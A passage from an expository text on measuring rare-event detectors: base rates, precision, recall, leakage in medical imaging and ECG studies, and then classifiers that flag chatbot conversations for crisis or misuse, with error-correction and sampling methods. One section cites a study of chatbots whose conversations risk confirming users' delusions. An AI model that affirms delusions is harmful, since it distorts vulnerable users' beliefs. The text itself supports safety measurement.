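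Recall also depends on image quality. Jong and colleagues tested two detectors, mainly to see how well they worked on poor images. The older one had a recall of 87% on videos recorded by experts and 61% on low-quality video frames, and the newer one had 96% and 78%. The comparison is rough because the expert recordings were scored as whole videos and the low-quality images as single frames, but a hospital with poorer images should not expect the recall measured on expert recordings.

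Jong and colleagues consider the newer detector ready for clinical use. About a fifth of the expert videos showed neoplasia, and the detector raised false alarms on about 26% of the others. At a base rate of 1%, its precision would be about 3.6%, nearly the same as the RARE25 winner's.

The ROC area can help to show when converting precision to a new base rate is unsafe, because a change in the base rate alone does not affect it. The Tokyo team's detector had an ROC area of 0.946 in cross-validation on the training images but 0.771 on a separate development set. It was worse at telling the two classes apart on the development set, so converting its precision from the training images would have given too high a figure.

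### Leakage between training and test data

Leakage, which occurs when information about the test data reaches the model before the test, can also make a test overstate recall and understate false alarms. The team that came third in RARE25 suspected leakage because its cross-validation scores were much better than its leaderboard scores. It had trained its networks on older collections of Barrett's images and could not rule out that some of them were also in the challenge's data.

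Altman (2026), in *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance*, measured the effect of one kind of leakage. People with Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome are born with an extra electrical connection in the heart, which can cause dangerous rhythms and leaves a subtle pattern on an electrocardiogram (ECG). Altman combined a German and a Chinese archive into a set of 66,951 recordings, of which 142 were labelled with the pattern, a base rate of 0.21%, or 471 negatives per positive.

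Altman split the recordings into ten parts, or folds. Eight were for developing the detectors, one was for occasional checks, and one was held back for a single final test. The German archive includes 2,930 repeat recordings, so a model could score well by recognising a patient it had already seen. Altman therefore kept all of a patient's recordings in the same fold. The Chinese archive has no patient identifiers, so Altman compared the 142 positive recordings with one another and found no near-duplicates, but did not check the negatives.

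A less obvious leak came from choosing which ECG measurements the models would use. Altman chose them once, using all eight development folds, and then cross-validated the models on the same folds, so each test fold had already influenced the choice. For two models, Altman repeated the choice in every round of cross-validation, leaving out the test fold. Their average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, fell from 0.727 to 0.613 and from 0.740 to 0.610.

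A common test for leakage did not reveal this problem. Altman shuffled the labels to remove any real signal and rebuilt five other detectors from the same families of measurements. Their average precision fell to 0.002 or 0.003, close to the base rate, as it should without leakage. Cross-validation scores can therefore be biased even when a test with shuffled labels finds no leakage.

The final system, which combines two detectors, had an average precision of 0.717 in cross-validation and 0.595 on the closed fold. The drop is about as large as the bias Altman measured, but it could also be due to chance, because the fold has only 14 positives and the 95% interval runs from 0.35 to 0.85.

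On that fold, the system found 8 of the 14 positives with 3 false alarms, for a precision of 73%. Precision can therefore be high even when the base rate is low. The false alarm rate was only 0.045%, and the lift was about 350 out of a possible 480. High recall is much harder to achieve. In cross-validation, reaching 93% recall meant flagging a tenth of all recordings, and precision fell to 2%, below that of the RARE25 winner.

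The false alarm rate may also be higher elsewhere. Altman ran the system on 10,344 American recordings, only two of them labelled with the pattern. At almost the same threshold, it raised nine alarms, all false. That is a false alarm rate of 0.087%, nearly twice the rate on the closed fold. Both rates are based on very few alarms, but if the higher one is right, precision on the closed fold's mix of recordings would be 58% instead of 73%.

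Some apparent false alarms may be labelling problems. In cross-validation, the system raised 105 alarms, and 25 were counted as false. Five of those 25 recordings had a separate code for a closely related pattern, and one had a less certain Wolff-Parkinson-White label. Counting these six as correct would raise precision from 76% to 82%.

### Average precision in two archives

The pattern is twice as common in the German archive (0.32%) as in the Chinese one (0.16%). Altman trained a detector on each archive and tested each detector on both. In the table, lift is average precision divided by the base rate, which differs from the lift at a single alarm threshold. Multiplying the lifts of the detector trained on Chinese recordings by the base rates gives its average precisions.

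| Trained on | Tested on | Average precision | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | German | 0.69 | 216 |
| German | Chinese | 0.45 | 278 |
| Chinese | Chinese | about 0.91 | 568 |
| Chinese | German | about 0.63 | 195 |

For the detector trained on German recordings, average precision fell in the new archive but lift rose. Lift rose even though the detector did not improve, because the lower base rate raised the maximum possible lift from 311 to 627, and dividing by the base rate overcorrects when precision is high.

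According to the conversion formula, the lower base rate would have reduced the average precision from 0.69 to no less than 0.53 if the recall and false alarm rate had stayed the same at every threshold. It fell to 0.45, so at least 0.08 of the drop came from worse detection. The ROC area also fell, from 0.994 to 0.963.

The higher base rate in the German archive should have slightly raised the average precision of the detector trained on Chinese recordings. Average precision fell by about 0.28 instead, so the drop understates how much worse the detector performed.

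Thresholds did not transfer either. The score that marked the top 1% of recordings was 0.0336 in the German archive and 0.0125 in the Chinese one. A hospital using the other archive's threshold would get a different recall and false alarm rate, and the conversion formula would be wrong even if the detector ranked patients equally well in both places. Altman's system therefore reports a recording's rank against a fixed reference set instead of a probability. Altman recommends measuring precision and recall again at each new hospital.

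## Finding rare dangerous conversations with AI systems

AI companies run classifiers over users' conversations to find signs of a mental health crisis or of misuse. These events are even rarer than cancer in endoscopic images, and no test like a biopsy can confirm the labels. The practice is recent. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at first looked for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations. They did not search for self-harm or distress, so the company did not see how common such conversations were.

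The estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The last column applies them to the 900 million weekly users reported in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 630,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.35 million |
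| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.35 million |

The share of users covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI warns that with events this rare, "even small differences in how we measure them" can change the numbers significantly. It also explains that a classifier with useful recall will produce some false alarms. But it gives neither the recall nor the false alarm rate, so readers cannot tell how far off the estimates might be.

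The error rate also depends on whether it is counted per message or per user. If a classifier wrongly flags one message in 10,000, and its mistakes are independent, each week it would wrongly flag about 1% of users who send 100 messages, more than six times the 0.15% in the table.

### Six times too many

Suppose 0.1% of conversations are dangerous, and a classifier has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.5%. A million conversations would give these counts:

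| | Dangerous | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,995 | 5,895 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 994,005 | 994,105 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier concentrates risk well, with a precision of 15% and a lift of 153. But it flags 0.59% of conversations, so a company that published the flagged share as its estimate of dangerous conversations would report almost six times the true rate.

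Whether 15% precision is enough depends on the response to a flagged conversation, as it did for the veterans' list. It may be enough for showing a helpline number, but it is far too low for calling the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes trained human reviewers who work alongside the automated system and experts who help with difficult cases.

### Correcting the flagged share

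Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for labels produced by a language model. The flagged share contains hits and false alarms:

flagged share = recall × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate).

Solving for the base rate gives

base rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate).

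In the example, (0.5895% − 0.5%) / (90% − 0.5%) = 0.1%, which is correct. But the formula needs a very accurate estimate of the false alarm rate. The next table shows the formula's results when the analyst assumes 0.5% but the true rate is slightly different.

| True false alarm rate | Flagged share | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.490% | −0.012% |
| 0.5% | 0.590% | 0.100% |
| 0.6% | 0.689% | 0.212% |

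An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false alarm rate makes the estimated number of dangerous conversations either negative or twice the true number. The formula subtracts the false alarms from a total that is mostly false alarms, so even a small error in their rate is large compared with what is left. Errors in recall change the estimate less. If the true recall were 60% instead of the assumed 90%, the estimate would be 0.066%.

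Some analysts replace negative estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when estimating how many pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers are similar. Its false alarm rate of 3.2% comes from 3 mistakes in 94 labelled pairs, with a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 9%. That uncertainty may be tolerable for a common event, but a zero obtained this way for a rare event would only show that the false alarm rate was too uncertain to estimate how common the event is.

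Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking the correction's denominator, recall minus the false alarm rate, before trusting the result. This difference is the Peirce score from the tornado forecasts. When it is small, the corrected estimate becomes unstable and can be worse than the raw one. The check is necessary but would miss the problem here, because the classifier's Peirce score is an excellent 0.895. For rare events, the analyst should also check that the flagged share is well above the false alarm rate.

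Fiedler also warns against reusing error rates measured elsewhere. When one language model graded biology answers from two other models, its Peirce score was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. So a company that measured its classifier's false alarm rate before releasing a new chatbot could not assume the rate still held after the release.

The correction also needs many labels. Measuring the false alarm rate well enough to estimate the base rate to within 0.02 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take about 600,000 conversations known to be ordinary. Labelling 96,000 random conversations would give the base rate directly with the same accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shortens the confidence interval by choosing how many labels of each class to collect. In this example, the best mix is about 235 ordinary conversations for every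 dangerous one.

Labeling a sample of the flagged conversations takes much less work. If 1,000 of them gave a precision of 15%, multiplying by the flagged share would put the hits at 0.08% to 0.10% of all conversations. This is a lower limit for the base rate, which also includes the misses, the only part still unknown.

### Newer figures

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. A small model passed 7.35% of them to a larger model, which rated how far each could distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. The larger model rated 0.076% of the 1.5 million as severe for "reality distortion potential", which covers cases such as confirming a user's delusions.

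With so many conversations, random sampling error is only about 0.004 percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is in the ratings. The larger model read 110,233 conversations and rated about 1,140 of them, or 1%, as severe. If it wrongly rated 1% of ordinary conversations as severe, false alarms could account for nearly all of these cases. Sharma and colleagues did not formally measure the false alarm rate. A person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, and the model gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Fifty conversations are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 1%.

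Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, provide the missing error rates for Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where several of them work. They sampled 20,000 conversations and ran a language model as a judge four times on each. The judge flagged a conversation if at least three runs found suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Clinicians who could not see the flags then read 600 randomly drawn conversations and found such content in six. The judge had flagged all six, along with five others.

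| | Event | Base rate | False alarm rate | How people checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% of weekly users | Not published | Outside experts reviewed the definitions |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% of conversations | Not measured | One person rated 50 conversations |
| Stamatis and colleagues | Suicidal thoughts or self-injury | 1.0% of conversations | 0.84% | Clinicians read 600 random conversations |

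The judge's precision was 6 out of 11, or 55%. At a base rate of 0.1%, the same error rates would give a precision of about 11%.

The Ash figures also show how uncertain the correction is. The judge flagged 2.4% of the 20,000 conversations, and correcting for a false alarm rate of 0.84% gives a base rate of 1.6%. But the 95% interval for the false alarm rate is 0.3% to 1.9%, which allows base rates from 2.1% down to 0.5%. The 600 random conversations alone give a similar range, 0.4% to 2.2%.

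Anthropic also runs a suicide and self-harm classifier on Claude's conversations, which triggers a banner with sources of help. It has not published the classifier's flag rate, recall or false alarm rate. The classifier is designed to flag fiction about suicide as well as possible suicidal thoughts, so even an exact flag rate would not show how many users were in danger.

### The conversations nobody reads

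Precision is easy to measure because reviewers read the flagged conversations anyway. Recall is harder because it also depends on the number of misses, and reviewers rarely read unflagged conversations. In the example, 100 misses are spread among 994,105 unflagged conversations, or about one in every 10,000.

A drop in recall is also hard to notice. If recall fell from 90% to 60%, the number of flags would fall by only 5%, from 5,895 to 5,595, because most flags are false alarms. Precision would fall from 15% to 11%, but that could equally happen because fewer users were in crisis.

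The recall estimate in the Ash study depends on the total number of events, which is unknown. Clinicians confirmed 80 conversations with suicidal thoughts or self-injury that Ash's safety classifier, which is separate from the judge, had missed. The chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. If 1% of the 20,000 conversations contained such content, there were 200 events and the safety classifier's recall was at most 60%. The judge and the safety classifier both flagged another 456 conversations. If all of those contained such content, recall could be as high as 85%.

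Missed conversations also tend to differ from the ones a classifier finds. OpenAI explains in *Helping people when they need it most* that when its safeguards fail to block content, the classifier has usually underestimated the content's severity. It has also written that signs of risk can be subtle or spread across many messages.

Outsiders can test recall with invented cases, since they decide which cases are emergencies. Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* (2026) describes such a test by researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine. Crisis alerts appeared inconsistently, even when the invented users described specific plans for self-harm. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that also found missing alerts. Such tests can expose serious failures, but the share of invented cases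 a system catches may differ from its recall on real conversations.

### Sampling unflagged conversations

The simplest way to look for misses is to read a random sample of unflagged conversations. If reviewers find no misses in n conversations, the true rate of misses among unflagged conversations could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. The table applies this rule to the example, assuming the 900 hits are known.

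| Unflagged conversations read, with no misses found | Highest plausible miss rate | Lowest plausible recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 15% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 48% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 90% |

Even after reading 30,000 conversations, which would take 1,000 hours at two minutes each, reviewers could only conclude that recall is probably at least 90%. With 100,000 conversations, they would expect to find ten misses, and the interval for recall would run from 83% to 95%.

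The same rule limits what the Ash study can show. The clinicians found no case among the 600 in which a user at risk got no crisis resources, so Stamatis and colleagues put the failure rate at no more than 0.5% of conversations. But only 1% of conversations contained suicidal thoughts or self-injury, so a failure rate of 0.5% would mean that half of those users got no crisis resources. The interval for the judge's recall is also wide, from 54% to 100%. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that a sample of this size could miss rare types of failure.

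Methods designed for common events can fail completely when dangerous conversations are rare. To build a set of mental health conversations, *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) used a language model to screen a larger collection, then included some of the rejected conversations in the experts' review. It searched again for missed conversations only if the experts accepted more than 5% of the rejected ones. If only 0.1% of conversations were dangerous, a classifier that missed all of them would easily pass this test.

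Stratified sampling divides the conversations into groups and samples some groups more heavily. For example, *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) checked a rule for selecting research papers by reviewing 120 of the 1,870 papers it had included and 120 of the 840 it had excluded, and found that the rule kept about nine in ten eligible papers. Each excluded paper in the sample represented seven. If 120 unflagged conversations were sampled in the earlier example, each would represent more than 8,000.

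When events are rare, grouping unflagged conversations by the classifier's score helps, because misses are more common just below the threshold. Suppose the scores divide them as follows. The last two columns show the most efficient way to allocate 27,000 labels.

| Score | Conversations | Misses | Labels | Conversations each label stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 70 | 4,400 | 2.3 |
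| Middle | 90,000 | 20 | 7,000 | 13 |
| Lowest | 894,105 | 10 | 15,600 | 57 |

These 27,000 labels give an estimate of the number of misses about as accurate as 100,000 random labels would. More than half of the 27,000 go to the lowest group, even though it contains only a tenth of the misses, because that group is so large that even a tiny miss rate there would matter.

Score-weighted sampling gives each conversation its own chance of selection, which rises with its score, instead of dividing conversations into groups. It weights each miss by one divided by its chance of selection. If the chances match those in the table, the method also needs about 27,000 labels. It needs fewer if finer differences in score help locate the misses.

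If the lowest scores are sampled very lightly, reviewers can't rule out a large number of misses. At a chance of one in 10,000, they would read about 90 of those 894,105 conversations and almost certainly find nothing dangerous. By the rule of three, there could still be nearly 30,000 misses among them. A classifier's worst mistakes are also among the low scores, which include dangerous conversations that it rated as clearly safe.

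Leaving out part of the data altogether is worse. *Disclosed Human-Capital Disruption and Firm-Specific Risk* (2026) looks for reports of workforce disruption in company calls. It measures miss rates by score range, but its separate check of yearly results for each company covers only the 173,273 excerpts that passed an earlier screen, which removed 1,662,177 others. If 1% of the removed excerpts described a disruption, the screen missed about 16,600, a third as many as the 49,840 the classifier flagged.

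### Labels from another model

A second language model could label 100,000 unflagged conversations quickly, but its mistakes would distort the estimate of the first classifier's recall. In the example, about ten of these conversations are dangerous ones that the first classifier missed. A second model with a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.1% would mark nine of the ten and about 100 ordinary conversations. Taking these labels as correct would lower the estimated recall from 90% to about 45%. If the second model instead had no false alarms but overlooked the same ten conversations, the estimate would be 100%.

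Human labels can cause the same problem. If reviewers wrongly marked one in 1,000 ordinary conversations as dangerous, they would double the apparent base rate, so a second person should check every positive label. In the Ash study, two psychologists reviewed each conversation that the judge flagged but the safety classifier did not. They agreed on 97% of them, and a third psychologist settled the rest.

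Sharma and colleagues tested their small screening model against a larger model's labels. The small model had removed 12% of the conversations that the larger model rated moderate or severe, suggesting a recall of 88%. But this figure leaves out any dangerous conversations that both models missed. The test also used conversations on which users had left feedback. The small model passed 22% of those, compared with 7% of ordinary traffic, so its recall on ordinary traffic may also differ.

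Running a model several times does not solve the problem, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. In one batch of 10,000 conversations, Ash's judge flagged 231 in exactly one of its four runs. If its false alarms were independent and happened at the rate this implies, fewer than one ordinary conversation in a million would get three or more flags, but clinicians found five such conversations among 594.

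Mistakes can also follow a pattern. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (2026) examined GPT-4.1 Mini's explanations when it screened people for psychiatric disorders. Its explanations for missed cases of anxiety mentioned more symptoms, but also more protective circumstances, than its explanations for cases it caught. For depression, its explanations for missed cases mentioned less evidence that the person was struggling to function. A second model that weighed the evidence in the same way would miss the same people.

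*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) treats errors as likely to be shared across models and prompts. Without correct labels for at least some cases, analysts can only calculate a range for the base rate, and the range depends on what they assume about the models' errors.

The second model is more useful for finding candidates. In the example, people would read the 109 conversations it marked instead of all 100,000, and find nine of the ten misses. *HealthBench-Psych* planned its search for misses this way, with a second model rereading the rejected conversations under a rubric based on the mistakes experts had found.

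People still have to read some conversations that neither model marked. *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (2026) sampled 100 child welfare records in which its model had found no substance problem, but a person reviewed only the possible misses that a keyword search picked out. A case described in unexpected words could therefore escape both the model and the search. Even if a person had read all 100 records, a miss rate of up to 3% would have remained possible.
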